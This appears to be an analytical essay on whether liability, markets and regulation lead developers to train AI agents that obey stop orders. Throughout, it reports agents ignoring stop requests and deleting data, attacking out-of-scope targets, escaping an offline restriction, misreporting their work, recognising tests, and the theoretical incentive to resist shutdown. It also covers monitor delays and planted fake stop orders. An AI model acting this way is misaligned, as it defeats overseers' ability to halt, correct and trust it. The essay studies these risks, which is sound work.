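Suppose the retailer's agent ignores an instruction to stop and wipes the customer database. The retailer spends $150,000 on restoring the data and loses $350,000 in sales. It has no claim under the EU Directive, because it is a company and uses the data for professional purposes. In the United States, the rule on purely financial losses will probably leave it with only a claim under its contract, which excludes lost sales and caps the seller's liability at one year's fees, or $24,000.

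If the retailer has a policy that covers restoration above the first $25,000, the insurer pays $125,000 and may then recover the $24,000 from the seller. If it does, the retailer bears $375,000 of the loss, the insurer $101,000 and the seller $24,000, which is less than 5%. If the policy has an AI exclusion, the retailer bears everything except the seller's $24,000.

Buyer and seller still bear most of the loss, as the market argument requires, but nearly all of the pressure on the seller comes from the customer's decision whether to buy again. A large retailer can add to that pressure before it signs by demanding a higher liability cap for losses that occur after it has ordered the agent to stop. A seller that is confident its agent will stop should be willing to agree. A small company such as PocketOS usually has to accept standard terms. Its customers, the car rental companies, are in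 an even weaker position because they have no contract with the agent's suppliers, though they could claim against PocketOS if their contracts with it allow.

#### A family's photographs

A father in Lyon asks an agent to remove duplicates from the family computer. It starts deleting originals, he types "stop", and it continues until 8,000 photographs are gone. The Directive gives him a much better claim than the retailer has. The photographs are private data, and the agent's failure to stop suggests a malfunction. If the company hides the logs, it risks a presumption against it. It also can't rely on a clause that excludes its liability. It could ask the court to reduce the award if he was at fault, perhaps because he dismissed a clear warning to make a backup.

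He may not recover much. He can claim for material losses, such as a €900 bill from a data recovery firm, but the photographs have no market price, and he can claim for the distress of losing them only as far as national law allows. Few people would go to court over €900. If the same fault affected 10,000 families and 2% of them claimed, the developer would pay €180,000 of the €9 million in recovery bills. The Directive allows someone to act on behalf of many injured people, and a single case for all 10,000 families would restore most of the developer's incentive to prevent such faults.

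A family in the United States is less likely to be compensated. The terms of service probably limit the developer's liability and may require arbitration instead of a court case. American courts have also disagreed about whether lost data count as property damage. Unless a court accepts that they do, the family may recover little more than its subscription fee.

#### A bystander's leg

A supermarket uses an agent to direct its delivery robots. An employee sees one heading for a pedestrian and presses stop, but the robot continues and breaks the pedestrian's leg. She has signed nothing, so no contract limits her claim. Under the EU Directive she can claim her medical costs and lost wages from the robot's manufacturer without proving that it was careless. She can also claim from the developer of the agent software if a defect in that software made the robot defective. Neither company would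 owe her less because the employee pressed the button late. In the United States she could argue that a working stop button was a reasonable alternative design, and in California no defendant could use the defence that the agent had acted on its own.

The supermarket is not the manufacturer, so she would have to show that it was negligent, for instance because it had never tested the stop function. If the stop function worked but the only employee on duty was watching 40 robots, the supermarket would be a more likely defendant than the manufacturer. Its general liability insurance would normally pay for a physical injury, unless the insurer had added an AI exclusion.

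In this case the law attaches a financial liability to ignoring a stop, and the buyer and seller cannot contract out of it. But the manufacturer can pay no more than its assets and insurance cover. If it is a start-up with €2 million in assets and insurance, and the accident paralyses a young surgeon whose losses come to €6 million, she may recover only a third from it. The Directive permits member states to compensate victims of insolvent companies from a separate scheme but does not oblige them to. And most of the agents that businesses now buy handle code, documents and help-desk requests, where they are far more likely to destroy a customer's data than to injure a stranger.

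## Whether the pressure reaches the training of models

A retailer that has lost customer records to an agent wants to prevent a repeat, but has little interest in how. The market argument's third premise is that this demand, together with liability, changes what developers reward in training. But if better software around the model satisfies the buyer, the pressure may never reach training.

### Buying controls instead of a deferential model

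The retailer can control the agent without a different model, by giving it a password that opens only two databases, logging every command and running it as a process that an engineer can kill. The substitution objection is that if these measures give the retailer all the control it wants, a developer wins no extra customers by also training for deference. Suppliers already offer such controls. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that on 28 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a system to stop agents straying beyond their instructions, and OpenAI confirmed that it was withholding a model that had done so. Developers sell controls too, and when Anthropic's customers wanted fewer approval requests, it gave them a classifier that checks each action from outside the model.

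In the cost model, the deferential agent prevents $20 of losses per task and costs the buyer $5 in delays. Suppose the buyer bears every loss and installs controls that block a share *b* of the overreaches, whichever agent it uses. Deference then saves only 20(1 − *b*) dollars per task. If the controls block half of the overreaches, deference still saves $5 more than it costs. If they block three-quarters, the savings only cover the cost of the delays. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the share of overreaches the controls block.

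Permissions are coarse, and nobody can list everything that is off-limits. OpenAI describes an exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, told agents to break into three simulated environments. The instructions named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. AISI also gave the agents live internet access to download tools. It intended them to attack only the simulated networks, but it could hardly have listed every other system they could reach.

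A buyer could instead forbid everything it has not listed. If software enforces that rule, an engineer has to step in whenever the agent needs something nobody thought to approve, such as a programming library. If the rule is only an instruction, the agent stays flexible, but the model has to obey. AISI gave this instruction in some simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model sometimes attacked unlisted targets anyway. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope, then went ahead because the action seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have realised that it was in a simulation. Still, a buyer who could trust a model to follow the instruction would need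 fewer restrictions and fewer engineers to lift them.

Controls can also use a lot of computing power and respond slowly. OpenAI monitors all work in which outside customers' copies of GPT-6 Astra use tools, which it says takes significant computing power. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training that was supposed to work offline got round a restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. By comparison, the agent at PocketOS took nine seconds to delete a database.

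Training has a cost advantage over controls because the developer pays for it once, while controls cost something on every task. If training a model to defer costs $100 million and the model performs a billion tasks, the training costs 10 cents a task. Deference is still worth $3 a task to a buyer whose controls already block 60% of overreaches. A developer that could charge even 30 cents a task for it would bring in three times what the training cost. But the developer can charge extra only if buyers can tell that its model is more deferential, and they rarely can after a short trial.

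OpenAI doesn't treat controls as a full substitute for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend. It calls alignment the "primary lever" against misbehaviour and monitoring an additional layer. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of a model's alignment. Once people use the model for real work, alignment and system-level controls matter more. A developer can cut a training cluster off from the internet, but customers buy an agent because it can reach their email, files and suppliers, and the more access it needs to be useful, the less they can rely on isolating it.

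### What lawmakers ask for

Laws on stopping AI mostly require a way to stop the system and don't regulate the model's own disposition. A company could meet the stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act by adding a reliable way to halt the process, without changing the model. The requirement also applies only to uses the Act treats as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and general-purpose coding does not normally count as one.

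The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 23 July 2026, takes a similar approach. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill had not become law by early October, when Perez wrote that Congress had enacted no federal regime for stopping AI.

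Lawmakers and insurers have the same practical reason to focus on the means of stopping a model, because an inspector can test a stop button far more easily than a model's tendency to comply when told to stop.

A legal duty to provide a stop could still affect training in some cases. If killing the retailer's migration halfway corrupts the data, the easiest way to guarantee a safe halt may be to train the agent to finish or undo the current batch when told to stop. And if a model learned to evade attempts to halt it, its developer could hardly claim to have kept the capability to shut it down. The developer would then have a legal reason to train against evasion, but only once evasion was common enough to put its compliance in doubt.

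Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments, meaning laws and similar documents, from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements to stop a system. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system could start again. His own proposals also rely on external control, including a duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at each point where that is possible, emergency powers over the infrastructure it runs on, and access to evidence for regulators and independent evaluators.

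### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez also examined what happened when AI systems caused harm. He took 1,480 incidents, dated 2003 to 2026, from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately answer them for the other 1,400. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, then recorded what stopped the system, if anything did, and what could have stopped it. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he had set in advance, and removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental.

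| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company's own decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

In about 80% of the remaining 1,213 incidents, nothing interrupted the system while it was causing harm. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. Technical cut-offs, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the rarest kind of stop, at 13% of the total.

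In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but did not. A more obedient model would not have helped in those cases, because nobody gave the order, but one that paused to ask might have. In 506 of the other 632, a means of stopping the system existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use it. American courts, for example, kept using the COMPAS software to predict reoffending for years after critics had documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because no institution had a process for suspending it. In the remaining 126, a stop was possible in principle, but nobody had built the necessary technology.

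For agentic systems the pattern reversed, and the missing element was mostly technical. This doesn't necessarily mean that developers have a commercial opening, because Perez's category of agentic systems is broad and includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. In 2016, a security robot in a shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The missing technology was a way to detect the hazard in time, which has little to do with whether the robot would have obeyed a guard. Perez's findings therefore suggest a need for better ways to stop agents, but they don't show that models' dispositions were the problem.

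Why stops were missing is also less certain than how many there were. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on what could have stopped it in only about 60%. When Perez checked a selected sample of 24 cases in which they had agreed, he changed their answer in five. The database also contains only publicly reported cases. If an engineer stops an agent before it does any damage, there is usually nothing to report, so the 80% failure rate probably overstates how often businesses fail to stop their systems.

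### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest case of a developer losing sales time over scope is OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It also fell short in how it told users about its work. According to Mint's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe and failed to say accurately what it had done.

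Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and "avoiding laziness", meaning that the model keeps going when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra had more of this persistence, which customers want, than earlier models, but it was not good enough at staying within its limits. Commercial pressure had probably already influenced its training, but by encouraging persistence, an effect that the market argument overlooks.

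OpenAI's planned remedy is some of the best evidence for the third premise. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This was meant to change what the model learned, whereas Replit and OpenClaw had responded to their failures by repairing the software around the model.

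#### How the replacement behaved

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November and reported their safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The main finding on alignment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, was that both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, particularly those of agents' work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

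OpenAI thus seems to have required GPT-6.2 Astra to meet roughly the standard of the model it was already selling. On one measure of honest reporting, GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra, although poor reporting had helped to keep GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Even the similar scores may overstate how well GPT-6.2 Astra behaves, because it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that unchanged scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. Besides changing the model, OpenAI expanded its monitoring and added safeguards against unauthorised actions by the models. A buyer cannot tell from the release how much the changes to the model and the external controls each contributed.

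A model can behave better in ordinary work but worse in other settings, as GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a group of tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, including warnings and the decisions of an automatic reviewer. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's simulated cybersecurity tests, it completed unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

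Some of that increase may reflect greater ability, since completing an attack takes skill, and AISI had removed the usual safeguards. The contrast is still what one would expect if developers train most carefully for the work customers pay for. Businesses buy coding agents for tasks like those in OpenAI's simulation, and few would notice how a model behaves in a simulated cyberattack.

#### What the delay cost

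If OpenAI had launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned, customers would have had an upgrade two and a half to seven weeks before 17 November. OpenAI continued to sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost only the extra business that a better model would have brought. Suppose a company with annual revenue of $50 billion expects an upgrade to raise that by 2%. Each week of delay would cost it about $19 million, so a delay as long as OpenAI's would cost roughly $50 million to $130 million.

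Such a sum would be small for OpenAI, which was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg (2026). Losing business customers to Anthropic could have cost it much more. Bloomberg reports that the two companies were competing for those customers and that GPT-6.2 Astra came out days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems for other safety reasons, so concern about scope may explain only part of the gap between releases.

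#### Customers, regulators, incidents and standards

In the statement published by ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain said, "When we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar." A company that expected to lose customers over disobedient agents would set such a bar. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* leads with the replacement's better documents, cleaner code and lower costs, including token prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra, rather than its obedience. Buyers may treat staying in scope as airline passengers treat safety, taking it for granted, choosing on price and quality, and leaving only if something goes badly wrong. That would give developers a reason to maintain a minimum standard but little reason to exceed it.

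No law appears to have required OpenAI to withhold the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for the company's practices to exceed legal requirements, and Perez notes that the main US executive order on advanced AI declines to authorise compulsory approval before release. The US government can still apply pressure at short notice. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and it restored full access only after training a classifier to block a known way round the safeguards. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request the same month. Both interventions concerned dangerous capabilities rather than disobedience, and Anthropic's classifier was a control outside the models themselves.

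State officials focused more directly on OpenAI's agents. Florida's attorney general asked a court to bar the company from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that Alabama had opened an investigation in late August. But President Trump had dismissed calls for stronger guardrails, so OpenAI had little reason to expect strict federal rules soon.

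The incidents that prompted those officials to act probably mattered more than the rules. In the preceding months, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and improperly accessed American and Australian government websites. OpenAI apologised for its handling of the Australian case on the day it confirmed that it would withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro points out that most such incidents happened during OpenAI's internal evaluations, not in customers' work, so the victims were largely outsiders. The incidents also hurt OpenAI through bad publicity and investigations, and the liability rules described above may yet hurt it more.

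OpenAI's response also covered work that customers never see. It restarted the training it had paused in August only under new requirements, and it kept many other workloads paused until they met stricter security rules. Alarm at the incidents therefore explains these measures better than fear of losing customers does.

OpenAI's own standards are the hardest cause to separate from the others. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said on 3 September that the company had to be willing to withhold further scaling when it was not confident enough of safety. It then held back a nearly finished product, which suggests that he meant it. But OpenAI introduced some of its requirements, including written safety cases for its models, after the break-in at Hugging Face, so incidents seem to have raised its standards. Customers' interests also help to explain why it applies them most strictly to products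 it sells. This supports the claim that pressure can change training, but much of the pressure came from harm to outsiders rather than from buyers choosing a rival.

### What developers say they train for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave. The reasons given in these documents are another clue to whether the developers are responding to customers.

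In the September 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI says a model should pursue only the goals its instructions imply, and must not adopt goals such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating resources. An agent should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which sets out what it may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause for approval. Each scope should also have a time or resource limit, after which the agent stops unless someone renews its permission. This goes further than requiring an agent to stop when asked, because it must also stop at the limit if nobody intervenes.

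The Model Spec gives reasons that buyers would share. An agent asked to clean up someone's desktop may misunderstand and delete all the files, or an agent may follow malicious instructions hidden in a website. But OpenAI also says the model itself may be misaligned and pursue the wrong goal, a risk that customers rarely ask about.

In the January 2026 version of its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of authorised people to correct, retrain or shut down its models. Claude may object openly, or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but may not resist through deception or sabotage. Anthropic's reason is that its training methods are imperfect, so a model could end up with bad values without knowing it, and people would then need to be able to find and repair the fault. Claude should put this kind of safety ahead of being helpful when the two conflict.

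Anthropic asks Claude to respect the restrictions that businesses set for a more commercial reason, that companies need to be able to rely on those restrictions to build products. Its policy, which is much like one a cautious buyer might write, also covers when to interrupt work. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, but the moment just before a destructive action is usually the best time to pause. If Claude cannot finish a task within the rules, it should say so rather than find a way round them.

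Developers cite customers mainly when they explain why models should stay in scope. When they explain why models should accept shutdown, they cite the risk that training was flawed. If those are their real reasons, market pressure helps to explain only part of what they train for. They would have a motive to train models to accept shutdown even if no customer asked for it, but that motive depends on the convictions of the people in charge, who can change their minds or lose their jobs.

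The documents also state aims and do not guarantee results. GPT-6 Astra violated the Model Spec when it took an action it had reasoned was out of scope. Publishing an aim is easy for a developer, so a better test of its priorities is what it does when keeping a promise would put it behind its rivals.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, contained a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic made the change a month after publishing the constitution.

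The two decisions are compatible. Training a model to accept correction can please customers, or at least need not drive them away, while a long pause could leave a company with an outdated product. The pledge also concerned whether to continue development, not how models should behave, so dropping it did not loosen Anthropic's requirements for Claude's behaviour. But training a model to defer also takes time. A developer that finds a fault shortly before a launch must choose between fixing it and launching on time. Under the new policy, Anthropic's willingness to wait depends partly on how close its competitors are.

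Anthropic says that its commitment to safe scaling has not changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI announced its pause in training, Anthropic argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. If so, Anthropic could have kept the pledge easily. The pledge would have been hardest to keep for a company that doubted its guardrails, though such a company would also have needed it most.

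The following month, OpenAI withheld a flagship model while competing with Anthropic for business customers, which shows that competition does not always stop a company from holding a model back. But OpenAI still had a capable product to sell, and it released a successor within two months. Neither company has shown that it would accept a delay long enough to lose its position. Many of the people who build these systems would rather not face that choice alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies publicly called for an international capacity to slow the development of automated AI, which would delay their rivals as well.

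## Whether the behaviour that sells is corrigibility

Customers can see whether an agent stops when told to, so they can reward developers whose agents do. The market argument's fourth premise is that this reward also produces corrigibility. Corrigibility is a stronger property, because a corrigible agent does nothing to prevent a stop even when its task would go better without one. Developers might train for corrigibility directly because buyers pay for it. Or they might train only for everyday obedience and find that it carries over to the rare occasions when an agent has a strong reason to resist and the means to do it.

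### What a buyer can find out about an agent

Economists classify the qualities of a product by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), separated qualities that shoppers can check before they buy, such as the fit of a jacket, from those they discover only in use, such as the taste of tinned fish. Michael Darby and Edi Karni, in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge even in normal use. For example, a patient whose appendix is removed feels the same whether or not it was diseased, so he never learns whether he needed the operation.

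The retailer can compare the prices of agents before it buys one. Once it uses the agent, it learns whether the agent stops when the engineer tells it to. But whether the agent would resist being stopped in a rare, high-stakes situation is a credence quality. That situation may never arise while the retailer owns the agent. If it does, and the agent conceals the problem that would have made the engineer say "stop", she won't know that it arose.

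Competition can supply qualities that customers notice in use, because disappointed customers don't buy again. It is much worse at supplying credence qualities, which customers can't easily judge even after using the product. A developer that spends money on them gains no customers unless people believe its claims, and a rival can make the same claims without spending the money.

### How often agents ignore a request to stop

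The fullest evidence on everyday stop requests comes from *ShutdownMod*, an October 2026 study in which Biyani and colleagues inserted such requests into recorded sessions. They drew 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs in real software for an agent to fix, Terminal-Bench 2 contains command-line tasks, and SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with coding agents. The researchers interrupted each recording at ten points with each of six requests, which ranged from a plain order to stop to a notice that a live system had failed and needed the computing power. Across seven models, this produced 63,000 tests.

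The agent could stop, postpone, refuse or first ask to have the request's digital signature checked, to confirm that the trusted operator had sent the request. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the agent postponed, refused or issued more commands for the task. They blocked those commands from running.

The first three columns of figures in the table give the percentage of requests that each model did not comply with. The next column gives results for a repeat of the Terminal-Bench test with no way to check who sent the request. The last shows how many of 32 fake requests, planted in files and query results, made the model stop.

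| Model | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat | Terminal-Bench, no signature check | Fake requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | <0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 12 |
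| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 23.0 | 1 |
| All seven | 0.8 | 3.6 | 1.4 | | |

These rates are low, and four of the models never failed on the developers' sessions. But the rates exclude some replies that a buyer would still dislike. If an agent gave an empty or garbled answer and did no more work, the researchers recorded no decision. This happened in 6% of all Terminal-Bench tests and in 20% of DeepSeek's, so the researchers recorded a clear stop in only 90% of tests across the seven models.

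A developer's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. A smaller test gave 19 models one plain order to stop in each of 50 SWE-bench tasks, with no signature check. Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5 always complied, but its Sonnet 5 carried on in 44% of the tasks. A business that tried one of the first two and then moved its routine work to the cheaper Sonnet 5 could find that the model often doesn't stop when told to.

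#### Refusals after the signature check

Some agents confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not stop. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after a successful check, compared with 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench. The SWE-chat share is high partly because agents there checked the signature in 74% of all tests. Non-compliance there was about 1.1% after a successful check and 2% otherwise. Agents chose for themselves whether to check, so the difference doesn't show that checking made them more likely to comply.

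Four-fifths of the SWE-chat responses that followed a successful check were postponements, and some look like clerical errors. In 18.5% of the non-compliant SWE-chat responses that the researchers could classify, the agent accepted the order without asking for a delay or mentioning unfinished work, but chose the command for postponing instead of the one for stopping. Better instructions could probably fix this mistake.

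#### The reasons that agents gave

A separate model sorted the agents' explanations into categories. On Terminal-Bench, the most common explanation, at 39%, was that the request looked suspicious, though few of the agents that gave this reason had used the signature check. On SWE-chat, the most common, at 26%, was that the task took priority. On SWE-bench, agents gave no reason in half of the non-compliant responses, said the work was nearly finished in 14%, and said the task took priority in 12%. A few agents treated the order to stop as a deadline. When told to terminate because the token budget was almost gone, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

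A buyer would want to deal with these reasons differently. Suspicion about who sent an order is a communication problem, and a reliable way to identify the engineer should reduce it. If an agent really disobeys a confirmed order because it puts its task first, the problem is its disposition. However, being close to finishing did not have a consistent effect. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of a session to 1.2% near the end, but on Terminal-Bench it peaked in the middle and then fell.

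### Real stops and fake ones

A buyer wants an agent that obeys the engineer and ignores a stranger who has typed an order into a customer record. Without a signature check, models tended to do only one of these. Gemini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok each ignored fewer than 8% of genuine requests on Terminal-Bench, but they stopped for 12 to 26 of the 32 fake ones. Qwen and Fable 5 were hard to fool but ignored 47.5% and 23% of the genuine requests. DeepSeek came closest to doing both well.

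Businesses want agents that follow real orders and resist malicious instructions hidden in documents. These demands could conflict, because a model trained hard to resist fake instructions may also dismiss real ones. The signature check cut the share of genuine requests that Fable 5 ignored on Terminal-Bench from 23% to zero. Biyani and colleagues did not repeat the fake requests with the check in place, so their study does not show whether the check also protects the models that were easy to fool.

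The conflict is also less severe than it looks from the totals. All the fake requests used the same wording, a human overseer's demand for an emergency halt. When a genuine request used that wording, Fable 5 obeyed in 96% of the Terminal-Bench tests, yet it stopped for only one of the 32 fakes. Kimi and DeepSeek obeyed every genuine request with that wording and five of the fakes. So models can already judge whether an order is real by where it appears. Fable 5 did badly overall mainly because of other requests, above all the warning about the token budget, which it ignored 70% of the time when it had no signature to check.

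Buyers can observe both failures and lose money from them, so the market should reward developers who reduce them. But an agent that can perfectly tell real orders from fake ones might still try to keep the engineer from giving a real one.

### What a user would notice

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it in about 9% of turns, so someone who takes 100 turns a day interrupts it about nine times. If the agent ignores 1.4% of those interruptions, the overall rate on SWE-chat, the user sees 9 × 0.014 = 0.126 ignored stops a day, or about one every eight working days. A team of ten would see more than one a day. If the clerical errors don't count, a single user would see one about every ten working days, which is still often enough to affect the next purchase.

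Three of the seven models account for all the failures on SWE-chat, so no model has the average rate. A user of Qwen would have a stop request ignored roughly every two days, and a user of Kimi or DeepSeek about every six. Someone who switched from Qwen to one of the four models with no failures would notice the improvement within a couple of weeks. Customers can therefore notice this kind of disobedience and punish it by switching models.

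Users may see less of it in practice than the calculation implies, because many interruptions are corrections rather than orders to shut down, and the software around the model often enforces the stop.

#### What a clean record proves

Each model faced about 3,000 requests on SWE-chat, and four of the models never failed. If the tests were independent of one another, a clean record would rule out true failure rates much above 0.1% at 95% confidence. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05).

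But the 3,000 tests came from only 50 sessions, with 60 tests in each. Suppose a model would fail all 60 tests in some sessions and none in the others. The researchers would then have only 50 independent observations. Even if the model failed in 5.8% of all sessions, a sample of 50 would contain no failures about 5% of the time. In that extreme case, the clean record rules out only failure rates above 5.8%, with 95% confidence.

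The truth is probably somewhere between these limits. If the correlation between two tests from the same session were 0.1, the 3,000 tests would count as about 435 independent ones, and the clean record would rule out only failure rates above 0.7%. A user who interrupts the agent nine times a day could then still see it ignore a stop about once every 16 working days. Biyani and colleagues themselves warn that observing no failures does not establish that there is no risk.

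More sessions would narrow the range for everyday stops, but all 50 were ordinary programming sessions, and a thousand more like them would contain few or no high-stakes stops. If one stop order in 100,000 were high-stakes, a user who gives nine orders each working day would wait about 44 years to see one. A developer whose customers give ten million orders a day would have 100 such cases a day to study, so pooled records could in principle reveal behaviour that no single buyer can see. They would not reveal an agent that had persuaded its user not to give the order, because there would be no order in the log.

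*ShutdownMod* has the same limitation. In its tests, the shutdown request always arrives, and the researchers record what the agent does next. They acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking for a shutdown would score as fully compliant. They suggest that later studies let agents tamper with the shutdown mechanism or influence whether the request comes.

### Models that recognise a test

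A buyer or certifier could stage an emergency instead of waiting for a rare real one. The result is informative only if the model behaves as it would in a real emergency, and models often recognise tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The estimates averaged 0.95 and 0.98 for transcripts from the two benchmarks. For those from SWE-chat, they averaged 0.43 before the stop request and 0.79 with it. Transcripts of real use from a separate collection averaged 0.81, so the two models rated the SWE-chat tests as no more artificial than real use.

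These scores reflect the judges' opinions, and the agents under test may have drawn other conclusions. Still, if models obeyed mainly because they recognised a test, one would expect more disobedience on SWE-chat than on the two benchmarks. The rate on SWE-chat fell between the benchmarks' rates. The comparison is weak because the three collections used different software and scoring rules, but it gives no sign that the everyday obedience in this study depended on models recognising a test.

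High-stakes tests are harder to disguise. A plain request to stop raised the SWE-chat score from 0.43 to 0.79, and a scenario in which the agent happens to find a way to disable its off-switch would presumably look even more suspicious. Suppose a model would resist 5% of real high-stakes requests to stop, recognises 95% of tests, and never resists in a test it recognises. In 1,000 staged emergencies it would resist two or three times, and its developer would conclude that the failure rate was about 0.25% instead of 5%.

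Training on such tests could make matters worse. A developer that penalises the two or three failures might teach the model to resist less, or might teach it to recognise the remaining tests. Either would improve the score, so a buyer who relied on a certificate would pay the same for both models.

### Why everyday obedience may not carry over

If buyers cannot reward corrigibility directly, the fourth premise depends on generalisation, meaning that what a model learns in ordinary work also governs its behaviour in situations that its training did not cover. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives a theoretical reason for doubt. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. He then proves three theorems about agents whose choices meet conditions that look innocuous, such as that their preference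 between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer. In rough terms:

- An agent that prefers the outcomes in which the button stays unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers the outcomes in which someone presses it will try to cause a press.
- An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
- An agent patient enough to be useful will accept a cost now in order to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the higher the cost it will accept.

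An invented example shows why patience matters. Suppose that finishing a project is worth 100 to an agent and that an engineer will press the button in ten steps with probability 0.5. By interfering now, the agent can cut that probability to 0.1, which raises the project's expected value by 40. If the agent values a gain 10% less for each step it has to wait, the interference is worth about 14 today. If it discounts by only 1% a step, the interference is worth about 36. The patient agent will therefore give up much more of its current work to stay switched on.

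Buyers pay for patient agents, which stay focused on a large job for hours and do extra work early on, such as writing tests, to get a better result. If Thornley's trade-off applies to real agents, this patience also strengthens their motive to resist shutdown, and customers will not notice while the agents have no effective way to resist.

That lack of opportunity also limits what a good record can prove. Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from Google's DeepMind. MuZero does not know that people could shut it down and could not stop them, so its preferences make no difference. Most business agents today run inside software that an engineer can shut down, so an agent that would resist if it could and one that never would can both stop promptly for years.

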